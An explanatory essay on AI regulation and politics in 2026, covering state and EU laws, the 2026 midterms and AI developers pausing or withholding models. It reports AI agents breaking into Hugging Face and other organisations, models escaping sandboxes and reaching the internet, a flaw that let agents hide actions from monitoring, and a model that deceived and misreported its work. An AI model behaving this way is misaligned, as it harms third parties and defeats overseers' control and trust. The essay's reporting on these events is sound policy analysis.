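California's next bill, SB 53, became law exactly a year after the veto. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* calls it the first state law specifically on frontier AI safety and transparency, and reports that Newsom described it as a blueprint for other states. Large developers must publish a yearly framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report on each new model before releasing it. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, they generally have 15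 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control. The bill's text, reproduced by Sidley, also requires them to send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally.

AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls the new law a "weaker sequel" meant to put the working group's recommendations into effect. SB 53 leaves out the earlier bill's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and its audits, which helps explain why it passed without a disaster. The few companies that must comply with such a law have less reason to fight it when it requires little of them. Anthropic publicly supported SB 53, which mostly required things the company already did. The evidence of danger had also grown since the veto, so the weaker requirements may not be the whole explanation.

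### New York, Illinois and the European Union

In mid-2025, according to Bommasani and colleagues, legislators in New York and Illinois were considering bills that would require frontier developers to publish safety plans and undergo yearly outside audits. Supporters of state laws argue that states can test new policies while Congress hesitates. Opponents fear that states will adopt conflicting rules. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, but its requirements don't begin until January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, also relies on disclosure and audits rather than limits on development.

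The EU's AI Act is older and broader. It came into force in August 2024 and has separate rules for general-purpose models and for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing whom to hire. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers who don't comply and, if necessary, make them restrict or withdraw a model. Druzin and colleagues object that the Act doesn't directly address the risk of extinction.

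The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. In November 2025, the Commission had proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards that companies would need weren't ready. The United States loosened its bank rules several years after the crisis that produced them, whereas the EU postponed these duties before they took effect. A law passed before a disaster may therefore not yet be in force when the disaster happens.

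Legislators in three US states and the EU passed AI laws before any AI catastrophe. But the state laws mainly require companies to disclose, report and submit to checks. SB 53, for example, doesn't set a level of risk at which a developer must stop. Of these laws, only the EU's gives a regulator clear power to take a dangerous model off the market.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Five days after SB 315 became law, OpenAI's AI agents began breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and OpenAI was testing how well these could hack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly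 isolated agents had joined the attack.

The attack was a focusing event but far from a catastrophe. In November, the law firm Baker Botts noted in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that none of the incidents disclosed by leading AI companies had caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. There were no bereaved families to write to Washington, as families had after the 1937 drug poisonings.

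The table shows what governments did next and whether each step had begun before the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Legally binding? | Begun before the break-in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 July | EU's postponement of high-risk duties takes effect | Yes | Yes |
| 2 August | EU gains power to fine developers of general-purpose models | Yes | Yes |
| August | White House finalises a framework for testing models | No | Yes |
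| September | California enacts more AI laws | Yes | Probably |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord | No | Apparently not |
| October | White House task force starts work | No | Apparently not |
| November–December | Members of Congress propose three strong bills | Only if passed | Partly |

California's legislators probably introduced the bills for the new laws before July, because the deadline is normally in February. But they can still amend a bill in August, so the break-in may have affected the details.

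President Trump signed an order in early June asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The scheme is voluntary and gives the government no authority to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The White House finalised the testing framework in August but hadn't published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

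### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed the accord. Companies promise to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and let an independent board committee review the results (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no means of enforcement.

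Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts this light approach with the June order, under which the government would examine models. So although public concern had grown since June, the White House now relied more on companies to police themselves. Sanger (2026) points out in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* that the accord resembles a pledge President Biden obtained from many of the same companies in 2023. The accord's main advance is a promise to give outside experts access to the development process and the power to raise the alarm. Sanger doubts that voluntary safeguards are enough, given that the companies themselves say earlier ones failed.

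Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, held its first official meeting on 15 October. It told companies to report incidents promptly and asked for a study of AI's risks, but didn't discuss new laws or rules (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). By December, the signatories of an AI accord had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and aimed to have board committees meet by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

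The federal centre that tests AI models has remained small. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The administration could have fixed all of this without a new law if it had wanted to prevent the next incident.

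### Stronger proposals in Congress

Congress moved towards tougher rules but hadn't passed any by early December. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in. That month senators were also negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In November, House members from both parties formed an AI safety caucus to assess the causes of future incidents and advise Congress on its response. Democrats, who won both chambers that month, also plan to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

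*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills, all proposed by 4 December, that would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, the only one with a Republican sponsor, would put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast models' capabilities grow.

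Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months, although the government could order emergency halts almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues think an 18-month delay is too long given how fast AI is developing. The delay could leave the country unprotected, but it would also give officials time to hire evaluators and write workable standards.

Anthropic's draft bill is narrower. As Baker Botts describes it, the government could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. This high threshold addresses the objection that precaution sacrifices too much for speculative gains, but it again requires proof of danger, which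 a government might not have until it was too late to prevent the harm.

### Whether the break-in caused the later steps

Some of the response clearly followed from the break-in. Hawley's inquiry was about it, and the accord commits companies to controls that stop their models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems. The remedy matches the event, which is the same kind of evidence that linked the 1938 safety requirement to the drug poisonings.

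The link is weaker for other steps. Baker Botts links a Federal Trade Commission investigation of AI companies to the recent breaches, especially the one at Hugging Face. But Axios reported in September that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Mandatory federal rules weren't a new idea either. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists a frontier safety bill that the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte introduced in June. Two years earlier, SB 1047 was meant to keep dangerous models off the market. Legislators mostly took up existing proposals, as Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict.

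The break-in came before both the September Senate draft, which would have overridden state laws, and the December bills, which would not, so it can't explain that difference either. The election in between may have mattered more, although different legislators wrote the bills. Pressure also came from several AI executives, who called for government oversight in the autumn, and from a spying scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia, which made senators less willing to trust technology companies. In a September poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A single poll taken after the break-in can't show whether the break-in changed anyone's mind.

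The break-in probably made strong federal rules easier to propose and gave companies a reason to accept outside auditors. It can't have caused the state laws that came before it, and it hadn't led to a binding federal rule by early December. The timing of future laws will be even weaker evidence of what prompted them. Sanger wrote in the autumn that new cases of misbehaving agents were appearing almost daily, so almost any AI law passed from then on would closely follow one.

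## Did voters reward the authors of AI laws in 2026?

Three state legislators who had written AI laws ran for the US House of Representatives in 2026, and two of them won. Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, lost. Scott Wiener, who won, wrote both of California's frontier AI bills, the one Newsom vetoed and the one he signed. Manny Rutinel, who also won, sponsored a Colorado law that Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, calls the country's first comprehensive AI bill.

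| Candidate | Race | Result | Votes counted at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores | Democratic primary, New York's 12th district, 23 June | Lost to Micah Lasher, 35% to 39% | 87% |
| Scott Wiener | General election, California's 11th district, 3 November | Beat Connie Chan, 55% to 44% | About 57% |
| Manny Rutinel | General election, Colorado's 8th district, 3 November | Beat Gabe Evans, about 56% to 41% | Election-night count |

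The New York figures come from Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*, the California figures from KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*, and the Colorado figures from KUNC's *Rutinel ousts Evans in decisive 8th District win* (2026). All three counts are partial, and when Chan conceded, she said she expected the gap to narrow significantly.

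Two wins out of three would be weak evidence even if the races had been alike. If writing an AI law made no difference and each candidate had an even chance, there would be a 50% chance of at least two of the three winning. The details of each race are more informative.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Much of the money in the New York race came from super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give to candidates or coordinate with them. Two super PAC networks fought over AI in 2026. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Public First, whose donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants stronger safeguards. But both networks support some guardrails, especially to protect children,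 according to a news article reprinted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025 and set out to make an example of Bores. Transformer compares this to 2024, when the cryptocurrency super PAC Fairshake spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost. Advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at the data company Palantir and for taking support from rival super PACs.

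Transformer reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Bores and that pro-safety super PACs spent more than $19 million for him, including over $13 million from Public First's network. A wire story carried by NDTV Profit (2026) gives Public First's share as $15 million. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) counted $21.3 million in federal records from the Leading the Future and Public First networks combined, which fits Transformer's figures better.

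Bores lost even though the super PACs supporting him outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one. But Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, also spent at least $10 million to help Lasher, which made spending on the two sides almost equal.

Lasher had other advantages. He was a protégé of Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, and had been Governor Hochul's policy director. Both endorsed him, even though Hochul had signed Bores's bill into law six months earlier. Lasher "also campaigned on AI safety", according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, and supported a national moratorium on building data centres, so voters could not treat the race as a choice for or against regulating AI. The candidates' views on Israel were another main theme, although the leading candidates mostly agreed, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah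 Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026).

Leading the Future may have helped Bores by making him famous. His odds of winning on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10% when the group entered the race to 31% the day before the vote. An independent poll in April showed him nine points behind, and by May every poll showed the candidates within four points. But Lasher's odds rose too, from 61% to 68%, so Bores gained mainly from the other candidates. Some of that gain would probably have happened anyway as weaker candidates faded.

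Nobody can separate the effect of the RAISE Act from the effect of the money, because the law attracted the money. Without the law, Leading the Future would have had little reason to attack Bores, and most of the donors who spent $19 million on him would probably have spent it elsewhere. A legislator deciding whether to sponsor a similar bill would care about the combined effect. In this race, that effect was apparently not enough to beat a favourite backed by the party, but little suggests that it ruined Bores's chances.

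The timing may also have mattered, because the primary took place less than three weeks before the year's most alarming AI incident, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### How Wiener and Rutinel won

Wiener's race is the easiest to separate from the national mood because both candidates were Democrats. California's top two primary candidates advance to the general election regardless of party. Wiener won even though Nancy Pelosi, who had held the seat for almost forty years, had endorsed Chan. Public First's network gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, a summary of a TechCrunch report.

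San Francisco's voters knew Wiener for much more than AI. Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026) describes a prolific lawmaker who had changed state policy on subjects from housing to transgender rights. A reporter at his election party said he had always called affordability his top priority (KALW's *Scott Weiner and Connie Chan respond as results come in* (2026)). In his victory statement, he promised to "rein in the threat of artificial intelligence", but listed this after lowering the cost of living, ending wars and holding Trump to account (JTA's *Scott Wiener claims Pelosi’s San Francisco seat in US midterms*). His win shows that a politician can write two contested AI bills and still win a seat in a city full of technology workers, but not that the bills won him votes.

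Rutinel put more emphasis on AI. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) says he made his support for state AI laws central to his campaign. He won his Colorado district by about 15 points, after his Republican opponent had carried it by less than one point in 2024. This swing of about 16 points needs no special explanation, because Democrats did well across the country in an election that CBS News (2026) calls a referendum on President Trump. They won control of both chambers of Congress and even took a Senate seat in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024.

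Rutinel gave a different explanation. He said families had decided the election "at kitchen tables", over the cost of groceries, petrol and healthcare (Townhall's *Democrat Manny Rutinel Flips Colorado House Seat Blue* (2026)).

Rutinel's primary in June is a slightly better test, because a swing towards Democrats can't explain a win over another Democrat. He was 26 points ahead of Shannon Bird when the Associated Press called the race. But The Colorado Sun's *Manny Rutinel defeats Shannon Bird in Democratic primary* (2026) reports that the two agreed on almost everything and that Rutinel argued a Latino should represent the district, where about 40% of residents are Latino. Groups that work to elect Latinos spent $3 million helping him, and a super PAC funded by Chris Larsen, a technology investor who favours regulating AI, spent $980,000.

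Even if AI had decided the race, the result would be weak evidence about whether politicians get credit for preventing rare disasters, because Colorado's law mainly concerns discrimination, such as an AI system unfairly rejecting people for jobs or loans. These harms are common enough for investigators to count, and the victims can complain.

### What the super PACs got for their money

The totals for AI spending vary widely because each covers something different.

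| Whose count | What it covers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Public First, reported by NDTV Profit | Public First's spending on the midterms | Over $63 million |
| NDTV Profit | Leading the Future's spending | At least $54 million |
| Tech Influence Watch, reported by Stan | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races | $79 million |
| Sledge | Both networks, primaries only | $50.7 million |

The first two figures add up to $117 million, well above Tech Influence Watch's $79 million. Only a small part of the difference comes from races outside Congress, such as Florida's election for governor, on which Leading the Future spent more than $2 million. Public First's total also comes from the network itself.

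NDTV Profit counted 41 winners among Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates (85%), with two races still undecided, and 10 among Public First's 17 (59%). The gap reflects which candidates each network chose more than its influence, since Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. A network that backed 40 candidates who each had a 98% chance of winning anyway, and eight who each had an even chance, could expect about 43 winners without changing any votes.

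The close races are more revealing, but the networks mostly avoided them. A few days before the general election, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races. Leading the Future's largest spending in such a race was on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. Two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million on her, by Stan's account, and she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost, as one would expect in a good year for Democrats. Miller and colleagues report that Elon Musk spent far more, roughly $224 million, supporting Republicans in Texas, where Democrats still won nearly every statewide race.

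The results are also harder to interpret because the networks' advertisements, as Curi notes, largely avoided AI. A voter might have learned about a candidate's old employer or character without finding out that AI regulation was the reason for the advertisement. The winners may not act as their supporters hoped. Byron Donalds, the Florida governor-elect whom Leading the Future backed, came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose.

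### What voters feared and what decided their votes

By November most American voters were worried about AI, but very few chose a candidate mainly because of it.

| Survey | What voters said |
|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | Two-thirds: AI will harm society more than help it |
| AP Voter Poll | About six in ten: AI will do more to hurt society |
| AP Voter Poll | About a quarter: AI was a "crucial" factor in their vote |
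| CBS exit poll | Over half: data centres were a major factor |
| New York Times/Siena poll, October | Less than 1%: AI and data centres were the most important issue |
| Gallup poll | AI and data centres ranked 10th of 11 issues |

The NBC figure comes from NDTV Profit. Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026) reports the results of the Associated Press survey of roughly 100,000 voters. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports the network's own results. The last two come from an analysis by the Cato Institute (2026), a think tank that favours light regulation.

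A quarter of voters can call AI crucial while fewer than one in a hundred call it the most important issue, because a voter can call many issues crucial but name only one as most important. In 2026 that was usually the economy. About nine in ten voters told the Associated Press that the cost of living was a crucial or major factor, so most voters would have had to rank AI above another serious concern to name it first.

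These national figures don't rule out an effect in particular districts. AI got far more attention in Manhattan than in most of the country, and even a few per cent of voters could decide a race as close as Bores's. A better test would be to ask voters in the three districts whether they knew about the candidate's AI law, and compare those who knew with otherwise similar voters who didn't.

The strongest public reaction was to data centres, the large buildings full of computers that AI companies depend on. Stan reports that voters rejected them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The Cato Institute cautions that 21 of the measures that passed were in Ohio, and some only required approval or changed zoning rules. Still, the CBS exit poll found that big majorities across the country opposed building one in their own community. Earlier CBS polling linked the scepticism to the environment and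 local resources.

People who vote against a data centre, like workers who fear losing their jobs to AI, are trying to stop something they can already see or expect to affect them directly. Politicians who oppose a data centre can point to an empty field and say what would have stood there, and their voters will believe them. A legislator who writes a law against AI-assisted biological weapons can't show voters what it prevented in the same way. Anger over data centres could help that legislator get elected if voters see both positions as standing up to technology companies, but that anger isn't evidence that voters value protection against a rare catastrophe.

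Opinions about data centres also changed fewer votes than their strength suggests. Most Republicans in the CBS poll didn't want a data centre in their area, yet they still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

### How each side explains the results

Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". His best evidence is that Wiener and Rutinel won and that Leading the Future's most expensive general-election effort failed. Bores, who had lost his race, said that an alliance with the worst parts of the AI industry was "kryptonite for a campaign". Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than they fear the industry's money. Polls support his view of what voters think, but give less support to the idea that many would change their vote.

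The industry's side can answer that its one big campaign against a candidate ended in his defeat, that most of its chosen candidates won, and that AI ranked near the bottom of voters' concerns. The Cato Institute concludes that many voters were thinking about AI, but that it was not a defining issue for many of them. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate. This is a strong point about what happens next, since the industry doesn't need to defeat every legislator who writes an AI law if it can persuade enough senators to block the law.

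The super PACs may have attacked Bores mainly to influence other politicians. An observer quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) said before the primary that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI regulation, and that the super PACs mostly wanted to send a message to other candidates. Legislators might heed that message even if the spending took no votes from Bores, because they would see only that he wrote an AI law, drew $8 million of opposition and lost.

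By the autumn, legislators seem to have had less reason to fear writing an AI law than in June. After Bores's defeat, Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future amid protests from OpenAI's employees. The investor Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, said he wouldn't donate again. Lasher said in his victory speech that he wouldn't take his cues from either of the big AI companies that had taken an interest in the race. Sherrod Brown, the original example of what happens to politicians who cross a technology lobby, won back a seat in the Senate in November after campaigning against data centres. There was still no good evidence, though, that writing an AI law wins votes.

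### Rewards for a stance

None of the three candidates asked voters to credit him with preventing a disaster, and none could have done so convincingly. Of the frontier AI bills that Bores and Wiener wrote, only SB 53 was in force by November, and nobody has shown that it stopped a catastrophe. Anyone who voted for these candidates because of AI was supporting their position on a danger people already feared, or expected them to act on it in Congress.

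That kind of reward is still useful because it can encourage politicians to act before a disaster, and it doesn't require anyone to know what would have happened otherwise. The most visible reward came from donors rather than voters. Besides the super PACs' spending on Bores, employees of AI companies gave more than $450,000 directly to his campaign. Much of this was probably meant to help shape future laws rather than to thank him for the last one, and some donors work for companies that the rules would affect. But he received the money before anyone could tell whether his law would work.

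Unlike Taleb's legislator, the politicians who wrote AI laws were running for office when most voters already expected harm from AI. If their laws work and years pass without a disaster, that fear will probably fade, and voters will have much less reason to support them.

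## What do AI developers gain or lose by holding a model back?

AI companies can act before any law requires it, by training more slowly, restricting who may use a model or not releasing it. The first well-known case of a company holding a model back came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage of text, but published only a small version. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

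Some AI researchers accused OpenAI of hype. Headlines about a model too dangerous to release brought the company far more attention than an ordinary release would have, and outsiders couldn't check whether the model was that dangerous. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full-size model, made with about $50,000 worth of computing. After that, holding the model back could do little to stop a determined abuser.

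In November OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. It could have found the same thing if the delay had worked, if GPT-2 had never been much use to criminals, or if criminals had used it and nobody had noticed that a machine wrote the text. No obvious wave of abuse followed the full release either, which is slightly better evidence that the model was harmless because OpenAI was no longer restricting it, though misuse could still have gone unnoticed. OpenAI also wanted the industry to practise careful release before models became more dangerous, and we can't judge whether that was worthwhile from the lack of visible misuse.

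The delay lost OpenAI some goodwill among researchers but no sales, because it had no product yet. By 2026 it had paying customers, who could go to a rival if it held a model back.

### When only one company waits

Suppose companies A and B each have a new model ready, and each model has a fault with a 1% chance of causing a disaster. Each fault would take three months to fix. A disaster would cost the public $500 billion, so each fix saves the public $5 billion on average. It would also lead to a crackdown costing each company $100 billion, whichever one caused the disaster. If both companies wait to fix their models, each loses $0.5 billion in delayed sales. If only one waits, it loses $3 billion in sales and its rival gains $2.5 billion. The table shows A's average gain or loss, including the risk of a crackdown.

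| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | −$0.5 billion | −$4 billion |
| A releases | +$1.5 billion | −$2 billion |

Developer A is $2 billion better off if it releases its model, whether or not developer B does the same. B faces the same choice, so both release and each loses $2 billion on average, four times as much as if both had waited.

If A waits alone, it gives up $3 billion in sales to halve the public's risk of a disaster, from 2% to 1%. If no disaster happens, nobody can tell whether A's decision made a difference, because there was a 98% chance of avoiding one even if A hadn't waited.

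A would wait if customers, staff and investors rewarded it with more than $2 billion. It would also wait if B were too far behind to release a model, because A would then lose no customers and would give up $0.5 billion in delayed sales to avoid an average loss of $1 billion.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic made a similar argument when it weakened its own rules. In 2023 it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a passage that committed the company to pause training temporarily if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures. The third version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February without that pledge.

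Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It now separates the precautions it will take regardless of its rivals from those it recommends to the whole industry. It still promises to delay its most capable models until it can make a strong case that they won't cause a catastrophe, but only while it believes it has "a significant lead" or if all its competitors can make such a case. As in the two-company example, a developer loses least by waiting when no rival is close behind.

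In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gives other reasons. It had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that didn't prove they were dangerous, and laboratory studies took so long that newer models had replaced the ones under study. The political climate had also turned against regulation. And one company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need government help.

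Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Futurism. This may be true, but it rests on a forecast, and Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Every other developer can use the same reasoning to justify continuing, so it gives no way to tell which of them should stop.

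The old pledge was also weaker than many people believed. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that a footnote already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors didn't have equivalent ones. The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could force a pause. They had doubted that the company would ever pause, and they conclude that it's better to be honest than to leave a promise in place that nobody will carry out.

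Even so, they see a loss in not pausing. A company that paused would credibly signal that it thought the danger was serious, and other companies and governments might respond. Publishing a worrying report but releasing the model anyway won't have the same effect. They also fear that other developers will use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that he expected some people to be upset.

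In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought doing so was appropriate. Any future pause would therefore be voluntary, and the company would have to justify the cost to its investors without a rule requiring it.

### What companies held back in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down or withheld models several times in 2026.

| When | What the company did | Before or after an incident? | How long |
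|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations | Before | Open-ended |
| August | OpenAI paused some training | After | Two weeks or more |
| Summer | Anthropic paused some riskier training environments | After | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | After | 11 days |
| September | OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Before release, but after other incidents | That version won't appear |
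| November | Anthropic postponed training of its next model | Before, by its own account | At least six weeks |

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, because it was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, which could help attackers as well as defenders. The company gave up general sales of the model. If its chief executive, Amodei, is right, it gained political influence in return. He writes that the model "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape", that many policymakers have become more open to taking action, and that rival companies now accept positions Anthropic had held for years. As with GPT-2, withholding the model also advertised its power, but this time selected organisations could try it on their own software, so outsiders had some way to check how capable it was.

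Both of OpenAI's pauses followed containment failures. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the August pause came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI said it stopped one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It still began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, so the pause doesn't seem to have weakened its market position much.

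Later that month a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found ways to escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to a company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October.

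This pause produced a result that outsiders could see. The agents discovered that attackers could exploit a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used by much of the web's software, and Brotli's developers released corrected versions after OpenAI told them. The internal repairs are harder for outsiders to judge. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses during an earlier review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

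Anthropic's summer pause followed a similar failure. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, and a month later it said it had stopped using some riskier training environments for several weeks. After incidents like these, a company that carried on as before would find that choice hard to defend if something worse happened. The pauses therefore fit the theory that organisations act to avoid blame at least as well as they fit the idea that restraint earns credit.

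### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra is a better test of restraint, because OpenAI withheld it before customers had used it. The company had planned to release it in October. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and exceeded its instructions without asking (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Major developers rarely shelve a model on safety grounds, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

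By cancelling the release, OpenAI lost the sales from one version but not its whole investment. It planned to keep the underlying model and train it further, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. It had also added two models to its range the week before and said that more were coming soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. The timing still looked expensive, because news of the cancellation came a day before OpenAI's annual conference for software developers, and Anthropic launched a new model, Sonnet 5.5, on the same day.

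Customers also had their own reasons not to want this model. A firm that gives an AI agent access to its files needs to know what the agent did, and doesn't want it doing things nobody asked for. OpenAI would probably have had to fix these faults even if it cared only about sales. A model that pleased every customer but had a small chance of helping someone build a biological weapon would be much harder to withhold, because customers wouldn't notice the danger.

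The cancellation didn't bring OpenAI much relief from governments either. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop the company from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Both were responses to earlier events, so they aren't evidence that officials ignored the decision, but they show that OpenAI was under pressure to be careful when it decided to cancel.

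### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. He said the delay was a precaution and that no safety or security incident had prompted it, but the evidence for this is his own statement. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption, but that the company hadn't confirmed them and some experts doubted them.

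Anthropic used the delay to improve the model's alignment (how well it follows human intentions and values) and to make its models harder to steal. It was moving more than 100 employees to this work, including some senior technical leaders, on top of the dozens already moved. It also reported finding and fixing more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff*. That number is the company's own and is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the problems were.

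Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead. He also wrote that setbacks in launching models had led to "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic had gone public only eleven days earlier, and its shares rose about 7% when trading opened after the announcement. At a market value of around $1.3 trillion, that is a gain of roughly $90 billion, far more than any plausible loss of sales from a six-week delay. An earlier blog post, *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, described a scenario in which a pause cost the company perhaps $2 billion of its value each day. But in that scenario Anthropic had a dangerous model it couldn't yet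 make safe, while the real delay was short and Anthropic didn't admit to any danger.

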